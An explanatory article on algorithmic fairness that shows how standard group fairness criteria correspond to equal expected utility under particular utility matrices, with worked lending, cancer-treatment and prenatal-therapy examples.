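# What a Decision Is Worth to the Person It Affects: Utility Functions in Algorithmic Fairness

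## What does a fairness criterion compare?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that rely on statistical predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, and courts use them to set bail. The predictions usually come from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field debates when the use of these systems is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, which is itself contested. The debate is older than the software, and researchers in the 1960s and 1970s were already proposing rival definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests (Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026).

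The current debate grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had been labeled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants labeled high-risk, about the same share in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both findings using the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The findings differ because ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe compared defendants labeled high-risk.

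Both sides still used the same general method, which researchers call group fairness. They divided people by a socially important attribute (here, race), calculated a rate for each group and asked whether the rates were equal. Other approaches exist, such as individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, but the criteria below all compare groups.

### From a prediction to a decision

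Suppose a bank must approve or refuse each loan applicant. The bank is the decision maker, and the applicant is the decision subject. The decision, D, is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The bank would like to know the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. But Y is unknown when the bank decides, which Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls the fundamental challenge of such decision systems.

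The bank does know other facts about the applicant, such as income and past payments. A model trained on data about earlier borrowers uses these facts to estimate the probability, p, that Y = 1. If p is 0.8, about 80 of every 100 applicants with the same recorded facts would repay, but nobody can tell from p whether this applicant is one of them. The estimate may also be wrong, and Baumann mentions measurement errors in the training data, missing variables and the effects of past biased decisions as reasons.

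To turn a probability into a decision, the bank needs a rule. The simplest is to approve everyone whose p is above a threshold and refuse everyone else. The threshold depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose, and decision theory provides a way to calculate it. Utility is a number that expresses how good or bad a result is for someone. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

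Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work through the calculation for a bank. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that a loan earns the bank 200 if the borrower repays and costs it 300 if the borrower defaults. The expected utility of an approval is then 200 × p − 300 × (1 − p), or 500 × p − 300. If a refusal brings the bank nothing, approval is the better choice whenever p is above 300/500 = 0.6. If the bank could instead earn 25 by investing the money elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 325/500 = 0.65. In general:

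threshold = (loss from a default + profit available elsewhere) / (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that a decision maker with no fairness requirement always does best with a threshold of this kind, provided that it prefers approving people with Y = 1 and refusing people with Y = 0. The formula includes only the bank's utilities, so how the loan helps or harms the applicant plays no part in setting the threshold.

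The formula also shows how a prediction differs from a decision. If the bank raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan earns 300, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5 (again with nothing to earn elsewhere). The predictions stay the same, but every applicant with a p between 0.5 and 0.6 now gets a loan. If more of these applicants belong to one group than to the other, the gap between the groups also changes. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore argue that the term "fair prediction" is misleading and that fairness belongs to the whole system, which includes both the model and the rule for using it.

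Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that the distinction between p and D matters even after the bank has fixed its threshold, when p determines D. Any verdict on the model holds only under the assumed rule, and a system that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another. They add that people judge predictions and decisions by different standards. The bank can check how accurate a prediction was against what the borrower actually did, but a decision has no such ground truth, so people judge it by its purpose and effects.

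The effects of a decision are distinct from both the decision and the prediction behind it. A prediction affects a borrower only through the decision it leads to. Approving a loan gives the borrower money to spend and an obligation to repay it, and the outcome depends on whether they can. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) describe how predictions lead to decisions, which lead to benefits and harms. They criticise much fairness research for considering only predictions and assuming that fair predictions will produce fair results.

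### The standard criteria

Let A stand for the group to which a person belongs, with the values 0 and 1 for two groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a bank cannot ensure fairness by deleting A from its data, because a model can often infer A from other features. A postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about ethnicity. The usual criteria therefore depend only on the values of D and Y in each group, not on how the model works inside.

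The base rate of group a is the share of its members with Y = 1. It is written P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a), where P means probability and the vertical bar means "among". Base rates often differ between groups. In the Broward County records, where Y = 1 means that the defendant reoffended, Chouldechova reports 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The simplest criterion, statistical parity (also called demographic parity), requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

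P(D = 1 ∣ A = 0) = P(D = 1 ∣ A = 1)

Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not they would repay. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by picking reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that if repayment rates differ between the groups, even a bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate it.

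Their own proposal, equality of opportunity, restricts the comparison to people with Y = 1:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 1)

Among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan. This share is called the true positive rate. The bank with perfect foresight now passes, because it approves every applicant who would repay. The criterion does not restrict how the bank treats people who would default.

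Equalized odds adds that condition. Favourable decisions must be equally common among people with Y = 1, as in the equation above, and also among people with Y = 0:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = 0) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = 1)

The rate for Y = 0 is the false positive rate, the rate in ProPublica's finding. Hardt and colleagues see a practical advantage in this stricter version because a model that predicts well only for the majority will fail it, which gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

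Predictive parity, finally, turns the question round. It starts from the people who received a favourable decision and requires that the same share of them have Y = 1 in each group:

P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = 1)

Predictive parity requires that the bank's approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Northpointe used this criterion in its defence. It is easy to confuse with equality of opportunity because both count the applicants who are approved and repay. Predictive parity divides that number by everyone the bank approved, while equality of opportunity divides it by everyone who would repay.

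These criteria generally conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova proved that a system with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, except when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Defrance and De Bie (2023) found in *Maximal Fairness* that any two of seven common criteria, each of which equalises a single quantity, can still hold together, although many sets of three cannot.

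### A lending example

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, one better off and one poorer. In the better-off group, 80 applicants would repay a loan. The bank approves 70 applicants, of whom 63 repay. In the poorer group, 50 applicants would repay. The bank approves 40 applicants, of whom 32 repay.

| | Better-off group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 63 | 32 |
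| Approved, defaults | 7 | 8 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 17 | 18 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 13 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

From these counts one can calculate the rate behind each criterion.

| Rate | Criterion | Better-off group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all applicants | Statistical parity | 70/100 = 0.70 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | Equality of opportunity | 63/80 = 0.79 | 32/50 = 0.64 |
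| Approvals among those who would default | Equalized odds (together with the row above) | 7/20 = 0.35 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| Repayments among those approved | Predictive parity | 63/70 = 0.90 | 32/40 = 0.80 |

The bank fails all four criteria, but the gaps suggest different complaints. By equality of opportunity, the bank is too hard on the poorer group, because a reliable applicant has a 64% chance of a loan in that group and a 79% chance in the other. By predictive parity, the bank might seem too lenient with the poorer group, because that group's approved applicants default twice as often (20% against 10%).

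The bank may have applied the same rule to everyone. Among better-off applicants, 90% of those approved and 57% of those refused would repay. Among poorer applicants, the figures are 80% and 30%. In both groups, the average probability of repayment is above 0.6 for the approved and below 0.6 for the refused, so the single threshold from the earlier calculation could have produced every number in the table. Approved applicants in the poorer group are closer to that threshold on average. Because a single standard can produce unequal rates, unequal rates do not show that a bank holds two groups to different standards.

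A real bank can count its approvals and, in time, its repayments. But it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the two rates in the middle rows.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, observe that the standard criteria compare the distribution of favourable decisions across groups but leave out their consequences. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about equality of opportunity, noting that equal approval rates among reliable applicants do not guarantee equal benefits if a loan is worth more to some people than to others.

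The table does not show how much better or worse off the bank's decisions left these 200 people. In the third row, the bank approves 35% of the better-off applicants who would default and only 16% of the poorer ones. Whether this favours the better-off depends on how default affects borrowers. The lower approval rate protects the poorer group if default ruins people, but puts that group at a disadvantage if defaulters lose little and have had the use of the money in the meantime. Similarly, the 32 poorer borrowers who repay may have gained more from their loans than the 63 better-off ones, or less, and the 18 reliable poorer applicants whom the bank turned away may or may not have been able to borrow elsewhere.

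## What do the standard criteria assume a decision is worth?

An approval rate counts every loan equally. Baumann and colleagues formalize this observation by proving that each standard criterion is equivalent to requiring equal expected utility across groups, provided that utility takes a particular, very simple form. The proofs show what a person must believe about the value of a loan to defend a criterion on the ground that it benefits the groups equally.

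### A utility function with four weights

The earlier threshold calculation used the bank's utilities. The decision subject needs a separate utility, U. A decision and an outcome can combine in four ways, so Baumann and colleagues use four weights, which form the utility matrix. Each weight's first index stands for the decision and its second for the outcome.

| | Y = 1 (would repay) | Y = 0 (would default) |
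|---|---|---|
| D = 1 (approved) | w11 | w10 |
| D = 0 (refused) | w01 | w00 |

A positive weight is a benefit and a negative weight is a harm. Written as a formula, the utility of one person is:

U = w11 × D × Y + w10 × D × (1 − Y) + w01 × (1 − D) × Y + w00 × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

Because D and Y are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms are always zero, and the remaining one equals the weight that applies. For an approved applicant who defaults, D = 1 and Y = 0, so U = w10.

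To compare groups, one takes the average utility in each, written E(U ∣ A = a), where E stands for expected value. Sometimes the comparison should cover only part of each group. Baumann and colleagues therefore add a feature J, which identifies people with an equal moral claim to utility, for example because of need or merit. Equality between the groups then means:

E(U ∣ J = j, A = 0) = E(U ∣ J = j, A = 1)

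All the standard criteria are based on equality, which is one possible pattern of justice. They differ in the weights and in the choice of J.

### Deriving three criteria

Statistical parity covers all applicants, so it needs no J. Suppose that an approval is worth b to everyone, whether or not they repay, and that a refusal is worth c. Then w11 = w10 = b and w01 = w00 = c. Since Y and 1 − Y add up to 1, the first two terms of the formula shrink to b × D and the last two to c × (1 − D):

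U = b × D + c × (1 − D) = c + (b − c) × D

The average of D in a group is its approval rate, so the group's average utility is:

E(U ∣ A = a) = c + (b − c) × P(D = 1 ∣ A = a)

Setting the two groups' average utilities equal, subtracting c from both sides and dividing by b − c gives P(D = 1 ∣ A = 0) = P(D = 1 ∣ A = 1), which is statistical parity. The division works only if b and c differ. If an approval and a refusal were worth the same, the groups would have equal average utility at any approval rates. In the simplest case, b is 1 and c is 0, so utility equals D, and the average utilities in the lending example are the approval rates of 0.70 and 0.40.

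For equality of opportunity, J is the outcome Y, and only people with Y = 1 count. For them, every term that contains 1 − Y is zero:

U = w01 + (w11 − w01) × D

E(U ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = w01 + (w11 − w01) × P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a)

The same subtraction and division produce equality of opportunity, provided that w11 and w01 differ. The other two weights, w10 and w00, drop out, so they could be −1,000 or +1,000 without affecting the criterion. Equality of opportunity therefore leaves people who would default out of the comparison, whatever a loan does to them, and does not imply that default is harmless.

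According to Baumann, anyone who demands equality of opportunity between men and women who apply for loans accepts that a loan has the same value for every individual, and for men as for women. They also accept that only people who would repay have a legitimate claim to utility, and that fairness means equal approval rates among those people, even if the result is undesirable for both men and women. Baumann considers each of these assumptions open to challenge, and asks in particular whether it is acceptable to ignore what happens to defaulters.

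In the case of predictive parity, J is the decision D, and only people with D = 1 count. The terms with 1 − D vanish:

U = w10 + (w11 − w10) × Y

E(U ∣ D = 1, A = a) = w10 + (w11 − w10) × P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = a)

Equal average utilities now amount to predictive parity, provided that w11 and w10 differ, because everyone in the comparison has received the same decision and utility varies only with the outcome. If a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default 0, the average utilities in the lending example are the repayment rates of 0.90 and 0.80. Understood as a difference in utility, the gap means that poorer borrowers' loans more often went badly for them, and it no longer suggests leniency towards the poorer group.

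The same steps yield the remaining criteria. In every row of the table, the weights that matter must be the same in both groups.

| Criterion | People compared | Utility varies with | Condition on the weights | Weights with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | D | w11 = w10, w01 = w00, w11 ≠ w01 | None |
| Conditional statistical parity | People alike in some legitimate respect, such as income | D | Same as above | None |
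| Equality of opportunity | Y = 1 | D | w11 ≠ w01 | w10, w00 |
| False positive rate parity | Y = 0 | D | w10 ≠ w00 | w11, w01 |
| Equalized odds | Y = 1 and Y = 0, separately | D | w11 ≠ w01, w10 ≠ w00 | None |
| Predictive parity | D = 1 | Y | w11 ≠ w10 | w01, w00 |
| False omission rate parity | D = 0 | Y | w01 ≠ w00 | w11, w10 |
| Sufficiency | D = 1 and D = 0, separately | Y | w11 ≠ w10, w01 ≠ w00 | None |

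False omission rate parity requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. Sufficiency combines it with predictive parity.

### What the choice of numbers changes

Utility has no natural unit, but these results do not depend on the scale. Multiplying all four weights by any nonzero number k and then adding a constant m changes each group's average from E to k × E + m, so whether the groups' averages are equal does not change. In the lending example, weights of 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal give averages of 0.70 and 0.40. Weights of 5 and 2 give 2 + 3 × 0.70 = 4.1 and 2 + 3 × 0.40 = 3.2. The gap triples from 0.3 to 0.9 because b − c is now 3 instead of 1, but a gap of zero would stay zero.

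The number k may be negative. Statistical parity requires b and c to differ, but b need not be the larger, so the same equation works for both loans and prison sentences. The sign of k determines which group a violation harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation on the COMPAS case in which officials use the scores to offer inmates helpful services instead of deciding who stays in prison. This changes only the sign of the utility and leaves the error rates the same. A higher false positive rate for Black inmates seems unfair to them if the result is prison, but not if the result is help.

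The proofs do not hold if only one group's weights change, because they subtract the same c from both sides and divide both sides by the same b − c, which requires both groups to have the same weights.

Suppose the bank approves half of its better-off applicants, for whom an approval is worth 1 and a refusal 0. Their average utility is 0.5. Suppose also that the difference between an approval and a refusal is twice as large for poorer applicants. An approval could be worth 2 to them and a refusal 0. If P is their approval rate, equal average utility requires 2 × P = 0.5, so the bank should approve 25% of them. Or an approval could be worth 1 and a refusal −1, perhaps because poorer applicants have nowhere else to borrow. Then −1 + 2 × P = 0.5, and the bank should approve 75%. Statistical parity would require 50% in both cases.

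When a decision matters more to one group, equal utility can therefore require fewer approvals for that group if its members gain more from a yes, or more approvals if they lose more from a no. Baumann and colleagues allow a separate utility matrix for each group, or even each individual, though they concede that such functions are harder to define.

### Who has a claim, and what the decision is worth to them

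Equality of opportunity uses Y to determine who belongs in the comparison, while predictive parity uses it to determine how well off an approved person is.

Equality of opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. This is different from assuming that a loan is valuable only to those applicants, which gives the utility function U = D × Y, where w11 is 1 and the other weights are 0. If everyone counts, a group's average utility under this function is the share of all its applicants who are approved and repay. In the lending example, this share is 63/100 for the better-off group and 32/100 for the poorer one, whereas equality of opportunity compares 63/80 with 32/50.

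The difference persists even when a bank satisfies equality of opportunity. Suppose 80% of applicants in the better-off group and 50% in the poorer group would repay, and the bank approves 80% of those who would repay in each group. The average of D × Y is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the better-off group and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in the poorer group. This is a large inequality if repayment measures what a loan is worth, but there is nothing to correct if repayment determines who has a claim to a loan.

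The two roles also require different kinds of argument. Whether a loan does more good to someone who can repay it is largely a factual question about borrowers' lives, while whether that person is more entitled to a loan is a moral question. The distinction is harder to see in lending because the ability to repay plausibly bears on both. It is clearer in a cancer-treatment example that Baumann and colleagues discuss, where side effects reduce what a drug is worth to a patient, but being prone to them doesn't make anyone less deserving of treatment.

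The decision has a similar but more awkward double role. In predictive parity, being approved gives a person a claim to equal utility, and neither need nor merit obviously supports such a claim. A bank could approve 70 of 100 better-off applicants and only 10 of 100 poorer ones and still satisfy predictive parity, as long as 90% of those approved in each group repaid. As a principle for distributing benefits, predictive parity leaves out the 90 poorer applicants whom the bank turned away.

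### Why D alone or Y alone is too narrow

Critics objected to the hidden valuation before these derivations existed. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, uses political philosophy to examine the field's criteria. Baumann and colleagues quote Binns's complaint that the criteria assume "a uniform valuation of decision outcomes across different populations". They also cite Finocchiaro and colleagues (2021), who compared machine learning with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for allocating things, and who likewise criticised the assumption that a positive classification is equally valuable to everyone.

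Given these derivations, the complaint fits statistical parity, which requires an approval to be worth the same to everyone. It is too strong for equality of opportunity, which allows an approval to have any effect on people who would default. It does not quite apply to predictive parity, which does not compare an approval with a refusal.

Baumann and colleagues object more generally that the standard criteria consider the distribution of D or of Y, as if utility were one or the other. Utility may depend on both, and on other facts such as a person's socioeconomic status. Earlier moral frameworks for fairness criteria, including one Baumann co-wrote, offered only two options, U = D and U = Y. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that the field often assumes utility is binary, and compares continuous values instead.

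In each comparison in the table of criteria, either the condition on the weights or the restriction to certain people leaves only two possible utilities. The average utility then depends only on how often each occurs, which is a rate. But a loan application has at least three results that an applicant may value differently: a repaid loan, a default and a refusal.

Suppose a repaid loan is worth 10 to the borrower and a refusal 0. If a default is worth −5, the counts in the lending example give the better-off group an average utility of 0.63 × 10 − 0.07 × 5 = 5.95 and the poorer group 0.32 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 2.8. If a default is worth −50, the averages are 2.8 and −0.8, so the bank's lending leaves the poorer group worse off, on average, than if the bank had refused everyone in it. The approval rates, true positive rates and repayment rates are the same whether a default is worth −5 or −50.

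Equalized odds comes closest to avoiding this criticism. It compares people who would repay with one another, and people who would default with one another, and it permits all four weights to differ. If it holds, the groups have equal average utility within each of these categories, however harmful a default may be. Their overall averages can still differ. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth 10 and a default −20, and that in each group 80% of the applicants who would repay get a loan, as do 20% of those who would default. In both groups, those who would repay then average 8 and those who would default average −4. But 80 of 100 better-off applicants would repay, compared with 50 of 100 poorer ones, so the overall averages are 5.6 and 2. Whether that difference is unfair depends on whether the ability to repay gives people a stronger claim to a loan, so equalized odds still depends on an answer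 to that question, even though it assumes little about the value of a loan.

Using a full utility function still means comparing group averages. A group in which half the members gain 10 and half lose 10 has the same average as a group to which nothing happens. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that equal averages can hide such differences within groups.

### Could the criteria measure something else?

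The proofs show that certain weights turn equal utility into a given criterion, but not that everyone who uses the criterion must accept those weights. Baumann recommends the framework for judging public claims of fairness, such as a company's claim that its system is fair because it satisfies equality of opportunity. If the company means that people in both groups benefit equally, it is reasonable to question the unstated utilities behind that claim. But a person might want equal rates for reasons unrelated to utility.

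In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) offer one such reason. They treat fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule that allocates goods. Under their standard of error fairness, a prediction algorithm is fair if its errors are unrelated to any characteristic of the people it assesses, even one that discrimination law does not protect, such as left-handedness. An allocation rule is just if it approximates a well-justified principle, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. A loan refusal can then be just but unfair. For example, a bank may lend to the applicants most likely to repay, which Kuppler and colleagues treat as an approximation of desert, but use a model that underestimates women's chances of repaying.

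The distinction undercuts a common defence of group criteria, which appeals to equality of opportunity. Theories of equality of opportunity concern access to goods such as jobs. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that these theories cannot justify any particular distribution of prediction errors. On this view, unequal error rates are a defect in a measuring instrument, and there is little point in asking what utility they express.

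The standard criteria are poor measures of predictive error because approval rates and true positive rates depend on the bank's threshold as well as on how good its predictions are. These rates also describe who gets a loan, so they belong at least partly to what Kuppler and colleagues call justice.

Their account of justice also needs some measure of what a decision is worth. One of their principles requires people to be as equal as possible after the allocation. They admit that applying it means defining the relevant outcome and estimating how much the good would improve it for each person. In their example, an institution has two units of a good for three candidates, whose outcomes would rise by 2, 3 and 4. Minimising inequality favours the candidates who would gain 2 and 4, because of where the three candidates start. Maximising the total gain favours those who would gain 3 and 4. The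 institution cannot apply either principle without knowing the gains. Separating prediction from allocation therefore defers the question of utility to the allocation step without answering it.

The separation is more convincing for criteria that concern scores. Calibration, in one version, requires that people with the same score have Y = 1 equally often in every group. Baumann and colleagues can express this as equal utility by treating the score as a moral claim and giving Y = 1 a value of 1. The algebra works, but it is hard to see why a predicted probability should entitle anyone to a good outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Brian Hedden justifies a strict form of calibration more simply, on the ground that without it the same score is different evidence for members of different groups. This argument assumes nothing about benefits. One could defend predictive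 parity similarly, by arguing that an approval should be equally good evidence of repayment in every group.

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness depends on how much the decision maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes the groups receive. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people feel resentment when others fail to show them goodwill. The utility in their theory is the decision maker's. A bank's attitudes to two kinds of error, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid, determine its threshold for lending. A bank that cares more about one group than another will set different thresholds for them.

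According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In the lending example, false positives are approved applicants who default, and false negatives are refused applicants who would have repaid. The ratio is 7/17 = 0.41 for the better-off group and 8/18 = 0.44 for the poorer one. The bank fails all four standard criteria but treats the groups almost alike by this test, which is consistent with a single threshold for everyone. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman considers such ratios only suggestive, because they also depend on base rates.

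The objection that software has no attitudes has little force against Babic and Johnson King, because the bank chooses the threshold, and its managers can care about borrowers or fail to. Binns raises this problem for theories on which discrimination is wrong because of the decision maker's mental states, since an algorithm cannot feel contempt or animosity. But Binns adds that the people who build a system can have bad intentions or negligently overlook its effects.

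A more serious problem is that equal thresholds may reflect equal indifference, as with the bank in the earlier calculation, which gave no weight to borrowers in either group. Thresholds are also hard to interpret when mistakes harm some people more than others. Robert Long, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error in each group, and therefore using different thresholds where the harms differ. If default ruins poorer borrowers but only inconveniences richer ones, a bank that cared equally about both might require a higher probability of repayment before lending to a poorer applicant. An outsider who saw only the two thresholds could easily mistake them for prejudice, and would need to know how a loan, a default and a refusal affect people in each group to tell the difference.

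## How does the ability to repay change what a loan is worth?

A borrower who repays a loan usually gains from it, while one who defaults may end up worse off. The value of a loan to an applicant therefore depends on p, the probability of repayment. The four weights of the utility matrix determine how high p must be for a loan to do more good than harm.

### The break-even probability

If the bank approves an applicant, the result is worth w11 with probability p and w10 with probability 1 − p. If it refuses, the result is worth w01 or w00, with the same probabilities. The expected utilities are:

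approval: p × w11 + (1 − p) × w10

refusal: p × w01 + (1 − p) × w00

Subtracting the second from the first gives the applicant's expected gain from an approval:

gain = p × (w11 − w01) − (1 − p) × (w00 − w10)

The first bracket is the amount by which an approval helps someone who would repay. The second is the amount by which it harms someone who would default. The gain is zero when p equals the break-even probability:

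break-even probability = (w00 − w10) / (w11 − w01 − w10 + w00)

As long as both brackets are positive, an applicant can expect to gain from an approval if p is above the applicant's threshold and to lose if it is below. The formula has the same structure as the one for the bank's threshold, but the bank and the applicant have different gains and losses, so the two thresholds are rarely equal.

Under statistical parity, there is no break-even probability. If an approval is worth 1 to everyone and a refusal 0, the expected gain from a loan is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 at any p, so even an applicant who is certain to default gains from one. Equality of opportunity does not fix w10 and w00, so the break-even probability can be close to 0 or close to 1.

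### A utility matrix for lending

Baumann fills in the matrix for a simplified loan, assuming that interest costs every borrower the same.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | +10 | −5 |
| Refused | −1 | 0 |

A borrower who repays benefits more from using the money as planned than they lose in interest. A borrower who defaults owes the full loan plus interest and will find it harder to borrow again. A refused applicant who would have repaid loses only the time it takes to apply elsewhere, assuming another bank approves the loan. A refused applicant who would have defaulted loses nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and it is difficult to measure how much a default harms a person.

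The break-even probability of repayment is (0 + 5) / (10 + 1 + 5 + 0) = 5/16, or about 0.31. With these weights, a loan can be worth taking even for someone who is more likely to default than to repay.

Of the 100 poorer applicants in the earlier lending example, the bank approved 32 who repaid and 8 who defaulted, and refused 18 who would have repaid. The group's average utility is (32 × 10 − 8 × 5 − 18 × 1) / 100 = 2.62. Suppose the bank now approves 30 more of the poorer applicants, of whom 12 repay. Their average p is 12/30 = 0.4, which is above 0.31. The group's average utility rises to 3.04, and its approval rate rises to 70%, the same as in the better-off group, so the bank satisfies statistical parity.

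The result changes if a default costs more:

| Cost of a default to the borrower | Break-even probability | Average utility with 40 approvals | Average utility with 70 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 2.62 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.22 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.42 | −0.86 |

If a default lowers a borrower's utility by 10, the 30 new borrowers' average probability of repaying is below break-even, and approving them makes the poorer group worse off. The gap between the groups also widens, from 3.21 to 3.69, although their approval rates are now equal. With a loss of 20, the poorer group would have been better off if the bank had refused everyone in it. These calculations apply the same weights to both groups, although a default may well harm a poorer borrower more.

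If some of the 30 have a p of 0.2, a loan leaves them worse off in expectation, even when the loss from a default is only 5 and the group's average rises.

The bank would not approve these applicants on its own, because they are below its threshold of 0.6. With the gains and losses assumed earlier, the 30 extra loans would cost it 18 × 300 − 12 × 200 = 3,000. Applicants with a repayment probability between 0.31 and 0.6 would benefit from a loan that the bank does not want to make. If a borrower loses more than 16.5 from a default, the applicant's break-even probability is above 0.6, and the bank makes a profit on some loans that leave their recipients worse off on average.

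A higher interest rate lowers the bank's threshold but raises the borrower's. When the bank raised its rate in the earlier example, its threshold fell from 0.6 to 0.5. A higher rate also makes a repaid loan less valuable to the borrower and a default more harmful. If the borrower's weights change from +10 for repayment and −5 for default to +8 and −7, the break-even probability rises from 0.31 to 7/16, or 0.44. A lender that charges more can therefore approve riskier applicants, but its loans are also worse for them.

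The smallest number in the matrix, the −1 for refusing a reliable applicant, depends on other lenders being willing to lend. If every bank uses similar data and a similar model, they may all refuse the same applicant. Changing the −1 to −8 lowers the break-even probability to 5/23, or about 0.22, so riskier loans become worth having.

Baumann uses the matrix in a sample audit of a bank that lends to men and women, based on a German credit dataset. Like equality of opportunity, the audit counts only people who would repay. The fairness score is the average utility of the men who would repay or of the women who would repay, whichever is lower, so the −5 never affects it. A bank could reach the maximum score of 10 by approving everyone, including people who are almost certain to default. Only the bank's interest in its own profits prevents this in the audit.

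### When treatment can harm

Medicine has clearer cases of favourable decisions that hurt some recipients. Baumann and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses predictions to decide which cancer patients should receive a new drug. In the version in Baumann's thesis, all the patients will die within a year, and the drug can only make that year better. Here Y = 1 means a patient would have no side effects. Patients who have side effects need a second treatment, which leaves them worse off than they would have been without the drug.

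The weights are in disability-adjusted life years, a measure used in public health. A value of −1 means one year of full health lost.

| | No side effects | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0 | −0.8 |
| Untreated | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Compared with no treatment, the drug leaves a patient 0.4 better off without side effects and 0.4 worse off with them. The break-even probability is (−0.4 + 0.8) / (0 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5.

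Both treatments are expensive, and the hospital gives the drug only to patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Clinical trials of the drug did not include enough people from a minority group, and its members are more likely to have side effects. The hospital therefore gives the drug to a smaller share of them. Someone might object that all patients deserve the drug equally and call for statistical parity.

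To equalise the rates, the hospital could treat more minority patients, but those it has not yet treated all have a p of 0.5 or less. For a patient with a p of 0.3, the expected result of treatment is 0.7 × −0.8 = −0.56, compared with −0.4 without it. The hospital could instead treat fewer majority patients, but an untreated patient with a p of 0.8 would then go from an expected −0.16 to −0.4. If the hospital does both, both groups end up worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

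The example depends on the coincidence that the threshold of 0.5, which the hospital chose because of costs, is also the patients' break-even probability. If high costs had led the hospital to choose 0.7 instead, untreated minority patients with a p between 0.5 and 0.7 would have benefited from treatment. An equal treatment rate might then help the minority, at least until the hospital ran out of such patients. Whether statistical parity harms a group depends on how the decision maker's threshold compares with that group's break-even probability, which cannot be determined from the treatment rates.

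In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) use an example that does not depend on exact numbers to test the idea that a system should satisfy statistical parity if two groups start life with the same potential and injustice then makes them unequal. In the example, every child has the same natural risk of a painful congenital disorder that drastically shortens life, but pollution during pregnancy raises that risk. Discrimination has made mothers in the green group poorer than mothers in the orange group, so more of them have to live near chemical factories and more of their children develop the disorder.

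In the example, a therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. If doctors follow the test, they treat more pregnancies in the green group, which violates statistical parity.

Suppose the disorder would affect 10 of 100 green children and 4 of 100 orange children. To equalise the treatment rates, doctors could withhold the therapy from 6 green children who need it, or treat 6 healthy orange children, giving them migraines. Either choice would harm some children without helping any. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that statistical parity would be wrong here, even though a grave injustice caused the inequality between the groups.

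Their argument is stronger than an appeal to the greatest total benefit, because nobody has to make a sacrifice for others. Each child gets the better of the two possible decisions, so nobody has a reason to complain about the test. With perfect prediction, p is always 0 or 1, so the sizes of the weights do not matter as long as the therapy is better for a child with the disorder and worse for a child without it.

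Real predictions are imperfect, which weakens the argument. If the test misses some children with the disorder, their parents could reasonably prefer that doctors treat more pregnancies, while the parents of healthy children could prefer that they treat fewer. Weighing these complaints requires knowing how large the harms are and using them to set a break-even probability. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that perfect prediction may be impossible in practice, but they need only one counterexample to refute a general rule.

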